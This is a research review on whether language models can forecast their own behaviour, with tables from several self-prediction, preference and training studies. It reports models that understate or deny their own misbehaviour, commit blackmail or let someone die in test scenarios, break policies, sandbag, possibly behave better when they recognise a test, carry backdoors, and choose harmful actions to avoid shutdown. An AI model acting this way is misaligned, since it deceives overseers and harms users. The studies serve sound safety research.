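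A model with poor results may still have such a signal. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer for themselves. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on this research, attributes some of the differences in results to how readily each model answers.

Good results don't establish privileged access either. The questions that one model gets wrong may be hard for most models, so it could delegate sensibly just by knowing what models generally find difficult. For some models, Ackerman controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. But questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, and a fuller test would check whether another model could predict the same failures.

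The Second Chance Game comes closer to self-prediction. Researchers give the model a question it has answered before, without showing it the answer it gave. They tell it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and ask for a different one. To follow the instruction reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt merely stated that the first response had been lost. The score is

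(g − n) / (1 − n),

where g is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the neutral version. If 20% change in the neutral version and 40% in the game, the score is 0.25.

A model could score well by choosing at random, because with four options a random choice differs from the first answer three times in four. Ackerman found that some models seemed to rely on strategies that required no self-knowledge. None of the alternative explanations tested could account for the success of OpenAI's GPT models, though the effect was modest. The models that did well on this test were not always those that did well in the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer and judging whether it will be right are different skills.

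## Tests of language models on behaviour across situations

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often it will misbehave in a certain kind of situation, rather than what the second character of one reply will be. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such rates. They used six small and medium-sized models and three large ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each large model with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving twelve model configurations in total.

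The study covers nine behaviours, including blackmail and giving in to a user who disagrees, and fifteen methods of predicting them. Some methods rely on asking the model itself, some on asking a different model, and some only on records of how other models behaved. The researchers chose the settings for each method on one set of situations and recorded thirteen results they expected. They then scored the methods' predictions once, on a separate test set. Nine of the expected results occurred, one occurred in part, and three did not.

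### One behaviour, step by step

In the test of caving to pushback, each situation is an exam subject from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. The model answers 20 questions on the subject. A simulated user then insists that a different option is right, and the researchers count how many of its correct answers the model abandons. If it gets 16 astronomy questions right and abandons 4 of those answers, its rate for astronomy is 25%.

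The researchers also ask the model in how many of 100 similar situations it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B answers 0 for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero. In a more generous version, the researchers show the model each of the 20 questions together with the user's objection, ask it to estimate its chance of changing its answer, and average the estimates. Llama's forecasts then correlate 0.20 with its measured rates across the 23 subjects in the test set. The average rate at which other models change their answers in each subject, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlates 0.37 with Llama's rates.

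Blandfort and Pawar find the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that sampling noise allows, by simulating pairs of repeat measurements and correlating them. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, so repeats that correlate at 0.81 give a ceiling of 0.90. Blandfort and Pawar drop any combination of model and behaviour whose repeats correlate below 0.5.

### From a description to the exact questions

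The table gives the average correlation with measured behaviour for six of the methods.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
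| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model that has only a description can barely predict which situations will cause it to make mistakes. Reading its own record improves its predictions, but the record helps other models just as much. Claude Sonnet 4, serving as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same records. When the six smaller models read one another's records, they predicted a model's behaviour equally well whether the record was their own (0.24) or another model's (0.25).

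The exact questions help a little more, although the typical result is still only 27% of the noise ceiling. In the decisive comparison, replacing "you" with a generic subject did not make the predictions worse. The generic question did better by about 0.03, which could be chance, but the data are compatible with an advantage of at most about 0.03 from asking about the model itself.

The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging many models' forecasts, which cancels errors that a single forecaster keeps, so it is fairer to compare single models. When constant forecasts are left out, a model's answers about itself correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

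Models behave somewhat alike, so even truly introspective answers would partly fit other models. The answers correlate 0.27 with the model's own behaviour, which correlates 0.53 with other models' behaviour. If the answers tracked only the model's own behaviour, the multiplication used earlier for noisy reports about a similar model implies that they should correlate with another model's behaviour at no more than about 0.14. The observed correlation is 0.25, which is what one would expect if the answers described AI assistants in general.

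The last line of the table depends on measurements of other models in the same situations, which a developer facing an untested situation doesn't have. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use it to find out how much behaviour models share, and don't require self-prediction to beat it.

### A flattering answer

The word "you" did change the level of the forecasts. Six of the nine behaviours are ones where a high rate is bad. When models had only a description, their forecasts for these were 15 percentage points lower about themselves than about AI agents in general. With the exact questions in view, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecast instead, so this isn't a general habit of giving low numbers. (The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results. They had predicted beforehand that models would understate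 their rates, and they did.)

Epley and Dunning's students also gave kinder forecasts about themselves than about their peers, but Blandfort and Pawar's study does not show that the two biases have a common cause. The models' bias seems to come partly from how they understand the question. In an experiment with closely matched wordings, 72% of the smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of their answers about a typical assistant. A model might reply that it would not do such a thing itself, but forecast 100% for a typical assistant in the same case, reasoning that such assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the first answer as a statement of policy and the second as an estimate of frequency.

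The difference between the two answers might reflect some self-knowledge. If so, it should be larger where a model's behaviour differs more from that of other models. The researchers tested this in four ways and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.05.

Models might also be able to predict their behaviour but not report it truthfully. One survey technique for embarrassing topics asks people only how many items on a list apply to them, so they don't have to admit to any particular one. When the researchers used it on the six smaller models, the average correlation with behaviour was zero. Asking in slang, with an assurance that models do this all the time, led one model to give informative forecasts of its misuse of tools (a correlation of 0.47), but it didn't work on the others. Describing the behaviour more precisely could increase denial. One Gemini model forecast on average that it would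 cheat on 75% of exam questions when the description was vague, and 0% when the question explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, removes much of the understatement but does not make the forecasts more accurate. The errors then go in both directions instead of mostly one. For forecasts made from a description, the average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. With the exact test questions, the averages were 24 and 23. For cheating on exams, forecasts from a description were 2 points too low for the model itself and 31 points too high for AI agents in general.

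### Larger models

The large models' forecasts from a description were no better than the small models' on the four behaviours that allowed a fair comparison (difference 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). When given the exact questions, the large models averaged 0.36 and the small ones 0.32. The large models did as well when asked about AI agents in general. Turning on reasoning improved forecasts from the exact questions for two of the three large models, and also improved those two models' answers about AI agents in general.

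This is weak evidence that size makes no difference, because the interval includes a worthwhile improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to rule out an advantage of more than 0.05 and could not. Across the twelve entries, models that did better on exam questions also tended to describe themselves more accurately, with a correlation of 0.48. That could easily be chance with so few entries, three of which are the same models with reasoning switched on, but a larger study might find a real trend.

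### How far the conclusion holds

The results differ greatly between behaviours, which the averages do not show. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for forecasts made with access to the exact test questions or their opening state.

| Behaviour | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
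| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Caving to pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Passing the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
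| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

For some of these behaviours, a model had hardly anything to know about itself in particular. Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in their accuracy is specific to one model. For picking wrong answers to gain points, the share is about 10%. Failing to beat the generic question on these two behaviours is therefore little evidence about self-knowledge.

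The airline tasks are a much better test of self-knowledge, because up to about 97% of the variation in policy-breaking is specific to the model. On both airline behaviours, the correlation between models' predictions and their actions was 0.20 higher when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. However, other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did. Each correlation also rests on only seven test situations, and two unrelated lists of seven numbers will correlate at 0.4 or more, in either direction, over a third of the time.

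Under one strict control, which allowed for how other models behave, forecasts made with the exact questions still had a small correlation with a model's behaviour (0.12, with a confidence interval that excludes zero). The correlation came mainly from demographic bias, where the researchers had predicted it, and from caving to pushback, where they had not. This could be self-knowledge, but the same correlation would also appear if a model read the questions in a sensible way that the other models' average behaviour happens not to reflect.

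In preliminary data on exam accuracy, models asked to forecast another named model's score gave answers that matched their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). They seem to have worked on the exam question while forecasting, so their own difficulty with it affected the forecast regardless of which model it was about. Binder and colleagues suspected something similar in their trained models. This is a kind of privileged access, but the models don't appear to identify the information as being about themselves, and the advantage for self-prediction on this task nearly vanished in the test set.

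In the airline tests, poor forecasts may just mean that long conversations are hard to foresee. The model sees only the opening state, while its behaviour emerges over as many as 40 steps with a simulated customer who keeps pushing. That explanation does not apply to the blackmail scenarios, where models saw all the emails and instructions. They still put their chance of misbehaving near zero in almost every scenario, although measured rates in some of the lethal scenarios reached 85%. The best predictions for this group came from having another model invent similar scenarios from a description and observing what the tested model did in them. This resource-intensive method scored 0.56 for the group but averaged only 0.14 across all nine behaviours.

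The scoring also leaves out some forecasts that may have been right. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in 20 attempts at each of the 24 blackmail-type situations, which left nothing to rank, so the study excluded them. A model that never blackmails anyone and forecasts 0% has predicted correctly, though it could have made the same forecast by describing a well-behaved assistant.

Such a model might not behave as well in use, because it may have recognised the test, and Blandfort and Pawar had no way of detecting whether it had. If models behave better when they think someone is testing them, the measured rates are too low and the real understatement is larger than the study found. The tests are all public or built from public questions, so familiarity with them should have made forecasting easier, but the forecasts were still poor.

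The study's main result therefore seems sound for single exchanges, where the model had all the information it needed and still did no better when asked about itself. The result is more tentative for long tasks. The researchers also trained models on their own records, which produced narrow gains and changed the behaviour they were learning to predict.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers and check whether its later choices fit. Because a stated preference is a self-report and not a forecast, the researcher has to infer from it what the model will do. These questionnaires are easy to run. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examine when and why the answers predict behaviour.

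*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that how well models' preferences predict their actions depends on the behaviour. The researchers paired 72 possible donation recipients in every combination and asked five unnamed leading models which of each pair they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of the two a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers were nearly identical, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the recipients less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

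Next, the researchers gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but there were too few trials to detect a small one.

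The advice is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are almost the same question. Trying harder for a favourite is a different kind of act, and the one that matters for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations picked up from text. Blandfort and Pawar add that such studies lack an outside view. If most models rank charities in much the same way, one model's preferences might predict another's advice just as well.

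A model with consistent preferences may not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. This gap might be good news if the preferences are harmful. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on whether such preferences work as incentives, describes models that rated the lives of people from some regions as much more valuable than those of others.

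The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. In the usual method, the model must pick a side both when stating its values and when resolving dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues also let models answer "depends" or "equal preference", and excluded those answers when compiling the rankings.

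| Where the model could decline to choose | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when stating its values | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| When stating its values and in the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model that has to choose between privacy and respect in the abstract may pick one more or less arbitrarily. If it can decline, its ranking rests on the comparisons where it has a definite view, and that ranking better predicts its choices in the dilemmas. But when models could decline in the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the few remaining choices made a poor ranking. A correlation near zero may then mean only that the models had few firm priorities, and doesn't show that they contradicted themselves.

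Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If a model fails to act on its values only because they aren't in its prompt, adding the ranking should make it more consistent. A few models became somewhat more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models.

In at least one case, models' stated preferences were the opposite of their revealed ones. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models in 2024 how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average. For six tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor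 had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on the algorithm half the time. On two of the tasks, predicting students' performance and predicting reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials.

The ratings were a bad guide to the bets, although the answers aren't strictly contradictory, because the rating question gave no track record and the bet did. But when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average difference in trust had almost disappeared and the models usually backed the better predictor. The ratings now favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did, reversing the earlier discrepancy. A gap found in one generation of models may therefore be missing or reversed in the next.

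Games allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can work out what a player with given preferences should do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used them to predict play in the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from actual play most consistently in how much money the model itself would receive. The mismatch affected the partner's payoff and the environment differently across games and models.

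### Forecasting success on long tasks

A user may want to know how likely an AI agent is to succeed at a long job before it starts, and how likely it is to have succeeded when it reports that it has finished. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, although among Claude models they were.

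The models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but they chose poorly because those estimates were wrong. Suppose a job earns an agent £1 if it succeeds and costs it £1 if it fails, so it should accept if its chance of success is above 50%. An agent that puts its chance at 70% expects to gain 40p and accepts. If its chance is really 40%, it will lose 20p on average, and better reasoning about the bet wouldn't help because the estimate itself is wrong.

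Agents can overestimate their chance of success even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that had finished their tasks estimated the probability that they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model's average estimate was 77%, but it had succeeded on 22% of tasks. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

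Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task, so a user could not correct the error by always subtracting 55 points. The right correction would depend on when the user asked. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

Neither result shows whether the models have privileged access to their abilities, because they may only be recognising tasks that most models find hard. The same was possible in the Delegate Game.

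A record of past failures seems more useful than introspection, but only for some models. When Barkan and colleagues had models fail at tasks earlier in the same prompt, some lowered their estimates and made much better decisions about which tasks to accept, while others stayed overconfident.

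## Training experiments: self-descriptions that change a model's behaviour

Training that changes a model's behaviour may also change how it describes itself, and training that changes its self-descriptions may also change its behaviour. A model trained to take risks may start to call itself a risk-taker, and one trained on stories about cautious AI systems may start to choose more cautiously. The first effect would help anyone who relies on self-reports, because the reports would change with the behaviour. The second would mean that writing about AI systems can help bring about what it describes, as a public forecast can.

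### Models that describe what they have learned to do

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of a single behaviour and then asked the models about themselves. In one experiment, the examples were economic decisions that always favoured risk, or always avoided it. A risk-seeking example might offer £50 for certain or a one in ten chance of £600, with the gamble as the chosen answer. In another experiment, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a certain word. None of the examples described the behaviour, but the trained models could still describe it, both in multiple-choice questions and in their own words.

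Nobody had told the models that they took risks, so the descriptions must somehow come from training on the choices. But this doesn't show that a model inferred its description from its own choices. Training on gambles may make a model write like a bold character in general, one that both gambles and calls itself bold. The description would then be accurate only because it and the choices had the same cause.

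It would help to ask the trained model whether people, or AI agents in general, also like to gamble. If it said they do, the training would have changed more than its description of itself. Betley and colleagues found that models could attribute different learned behaviours to different personas (characters that the model plays). A single change of tone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a model could have learned a separate character for each persona.

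Betley and colleagues also studied backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only after a particular trigger. They found some evidence that a model can recognise that it has one. This could help developers, because ordinary tests will miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

Liking risk is a strong, simple tendency with an everyday name. It is harder for a model to learn how often it does something in one kind of situation compared with another.

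### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to predict their own tendency to answer yes. Suppose a model answers yes to "Would you take the risk?" 80% of the time, but answers no to "Would you avoid the risk?" only 50% of the time. Both answers describe the model as risk-taking, so the 30-point gap measures how far it leans towards yes. One model's gaps are almost unrelated to another's, so knowing how AI models usually behave is little help in predicting them.

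Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer yes. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate of yes answers. After one round of training, the researchers measured the behaviour again and tested the models on 40 categories of question they had held back. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps.

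| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | How far the gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted themselves better after training, but their behaviour had also changed, even though they were trained only to describe it. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training, and give Llama as the main example. As labelled, their table shows this for Qwen and the opposite for Llama. If two of its columns are swapped, the two results are reversed. Either way, the models' self-descriptions correlate about equally with their old and new behaviour where behaviour changed least, and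 the two correlations clearly differ where it changed most. A developer who trains a model to describe itself therefore has to measure its behaviour again.

The effects of the training carried over only partly to other tests. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose in all four models, by between 0.04 and 0.41. Some of this rise came from the models becoming more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtracted the change in how well other models' behaviour predicted the trained model's. This reduced Gemma's gain from 0.41 to 0.29. DeepSeek's gain grew from 0.04 to 0.14, but only because other models' behaviour predicted its own less well after training. A gain calculated this way therefore isn't always an improvement in self-prediction.

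Training did not lead to a consistent gain on exam accuracy or caving to pushback. The results for using forbidden tools were erratic. When the models were shown the exact test scenarios, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72 after training, while Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13 after the same kind of training.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 questions about features of single replies. The training worked well for single replies, but the models' descriptions of how they behave across situations improved only slightly.

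| Model | Accuracy on single replies | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour across situations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

They suggest a reason. While a model works out a reply, its internal activity contains information about that reply, so training only has to connect this information to the answer. No single computation contains a rate across many situations, so training can only teach the model to associate a number with a type of question, which won't help with other types.

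Researchers could test this hypothesis by showing a model all the questions from one category and asking for its overall rate, then asking about each question separately and averaging the answers. If the difficulty lies in adding up many possible replies, the second method should be more accurate.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

Zeng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To get many examples of prompts whose answers do or don't change after an edit, they had a second model propose edits to questions from about 100 public datasets. The model in training answered each question with and without the edit. If an edit didn't have its intended effect, the second model revised it or the researchers dropped it. A fully correct prediction earned one point, and an answer in the required format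 earned another half point.

Training on a mixture of question types raised the average skill of all three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The method also worked on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All the test prompts came from datasets excluded from training.

Training on one type of question often improved predictions on other types, though unevenly. Fine-tuning on the correct answers instead made models fail on question types outside the training, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned on correct answers, which may partly explain why their gains were narrow. But the two studies tested different kinds of prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar did not try reinforcement learning for comparison.

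Zeng and colleagues built a harder training set from long conversations that tested behaviours such as self-preservation. The model had to predict how a judge would score its behaviour, from 1 to 10, if someone changed an earlier part of the conversation. Training on this set alone improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's predictions about single answers but made Qwen3-8B's worse.

Nearly all the correct answers used in training came from the model before it was trained, so training may have taught it to describe its old behaviour. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training, updating the answers as the model changed, and found no significant difference in performance. This suggests that the behaviour did not change much, although it doesn't measure the change directly. The final scores compared each trained model's self-descriptions with its own new behaviour, so the gains can't come only from accurate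 descriptions of the old behaviour.

An advantage of keeping the correct answers fixed is that the model can't earn a higher reward by changing its behaviour to match its forecasts. This rules out a direct incentive for what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

The predictions improved, but there were no consistent signs of privileged access. The trained Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B against GPT-OSS-20B, they found an advantage for self-prediction. Both comparisons used the same type of question (how often an edit would change the answer), so the results depend on which models are compared. Zeng and colleagues think that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own.

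### Imitators that expect to play badly

A model can act on a wrong prediction of its own behaviour even when nobody asks it for one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen when developers turn a model that predicts other players into a player. The developers train the model on many recorded games, tell it that the current game will end in a win, and let it make the moves it then considers likely.

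One example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who opens with a diamond but chooses a heart later loses.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. After opening with a diamond, they chose two more only a quarter of the time, so opening with a heart served them better. Among games that ended in a win, the share that opened with a diamond is

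(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

The model has learned this correctly, so it opens with a diamond only a third of the time. But if it does, it will certainly choose two more, because no other continuation wins. Its chance of winning after opening with a diamond is therefore 100%, but it chooses its opening as if the chance were 25%. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, where the policy is the rule the model uses to choose its moves. The incoherence makes the model too cautious, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

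Retraining the model on its own winning games helps. In these games a diamond opening always led to a win, so the next version opens with a diamond more often. More data from the same players wouldn't help, because the model already predicts those players perfectly.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the training data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on them and told it will win | 33% | 67% |
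| After retraining once on its own wins | 50% | 75% |
| After retraining twice | 67% | 83% |
| After retraining three times | 80% | 90% |

The odds of opening with a diamond double each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finite numbers of rounds, situations and moves, provided that the original players sometimes tried every move. (People in the investment experiment also seemed to allow for mistakes that they would hardly ever make, but nothing suggests that they had learned this by imitating worse investors.)

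Douglas and colleagues then trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play against an opponent that moved at random, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. When the network moved first, its average score was 0.71. Retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised this to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. When it moved second, which it never did in the retraining games, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

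The improvement fits the theory, but practice might improve a player for other reasons. The experiment also measured incoherence directly, as the difference between the moves the network made when told it would win and the moves it made otherwise. Incoherence did not fall steadily, and when the network moved first, it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. The theorem only implies that incoherence disappears in the long run, so these figures neither contradict nor confirm it. The experiment also doesn't show how much the problem affects language models, which are routinely trained further on their own outputs.

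A related error arises when a model imitates experts who had information it lacks. In another of their experiments, a network learned from experts who opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. The last five settings changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The network learned that the lock opened after an expert set the switches, so it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock too. Training the network on its own attempts cut the error in this prediction from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 would be perfect, but hardly changed its success rate, which went from 16.3% to 17.1%.

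### Descriptions of AI in the training text

The text used to train language models includes a lot about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's choices. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult decisions and chose well or badly.

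The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The second option counts as misaligned, meaning it serves the AI's aims against its developers' wishes. About two thirds of the questions involved situations similar to those in the artificial documents. The remaining third came from textbooks and involved situations the documents didn't cover.

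| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even in situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by six points in situations the documents covered and not at all in others. Each version of the model was also trained only once, so some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Removing text about AI had a clearer effect, but the filter flagged about 9% of the main training data, including stories about other non-human villains,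 so the models differed in more than what they had learned about AI.

All four models received the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early made it easier for the later training to remove. The bad examples caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices only when the researchers added the documents at a different point in training.

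Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only during the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as including them throughout. After the further training, 15% of the model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13% when the documents were there from the start. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. It also did not prevent a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples from starting to misbehave more widely.

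The models may not have learned anything about themselves. The documents describe AI systems in general and explain why the AI rejected the worse option. A model might learn from them which kinds of reasons make an option right, and apply this to whoever the question is about. The main comparison did not include a model trained on documents about people making the same good choices. If that training worked equally well, calling the effect self-fulfilling would be misleading.

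The test also measured how the models answered questions rather than how they acted. Choosing an option in a described situation is close to predicting one's own behaviour, and Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how the model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools. Larger models have put their chance of committing blackmail near zero and then often committed it, so a better score on such questions may not mean better behaviour.

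Instructions can change what a model chooses without any training. *The Artificial Self*, a study of how models respond to different identities, placed an AI assistant in a simulated company where it could take a harmful action or be shut down. Changing the assistant's identity in the prompt affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. This evidence is closer to action, but a prompt is also an instruction, and a model may treat "you are this kind of assistant" as a request to act like one. Telling a model about itself also doesn't always have the expected effect. When Mahajan and colleagues showed models the models' own ranking of values, many became less consistent with it.

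### An essay that changes the next answer

A model can also influence itself within a single conversation, because everything it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next reply. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments in which students write an essay against their own view. They asked GPT-4o for an essay praising Vladimir Putin, criticising him, or discussing a topic in statistics. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and give its true view, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

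Some prompts required the essay. Others said the model was free to choose which side to argue, but that one side would be more useful to the researchers. The second study had 150 conversations for each of its six combinations of essay and prompt. The table gives ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Rating of Putin after a demand | Rating of Putin after an apparent choice |
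|---|---|---|
| In favour | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| On statistics | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Against | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essays shifted the ratings strongly, even when the prompt gave the model no choice. The shift was larger when the model appeared to have a choice, and this was clear for favourable essays. For critical essays, the difference between choice and no choice was small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical ratings. The effect of choice remained after the researchers controlled for another model's ratings of the essays' quality, so better essays don't seem to explain it.

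Lehr and colleagues accept that the basic shift could be a context-window effect, in which praise earlier in a conversation makes later praise more likely. But they argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on choice, so they see the larger shift after a choice as a sign of something like a human self. Cummins and colleagues reply that the results are context-window effects. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they never claimed the model was sentient and that new data refute the objection.

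A model trained on human writing could have learned that people who volunteer to praise a politician are more likely to admire him than people who do so under orders, which weakens the argument from choice. A conversation in which the assistant chose to write the praise would then be better evidence that the assistant admires Putin, and the model would continue it accordingly. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which a model guesses the name of a paper's author and then treats its guess as information.

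The comparison with people is also uncertain. When 39 laboratories repeated the essay experiment with students, freedom to refuse did not produce the larger shift in opinion that dissonance theory predicts. If GPT-4o responds to choice more than people do, it may be reproducing the textbook account of human behaviour rather than how people actually behave. The large standardised effects also do not mean that the model is more suggestible than a person, because they depend on how much its answers vary between repeated conversations, and those answers may vary much less than opinions do between people.

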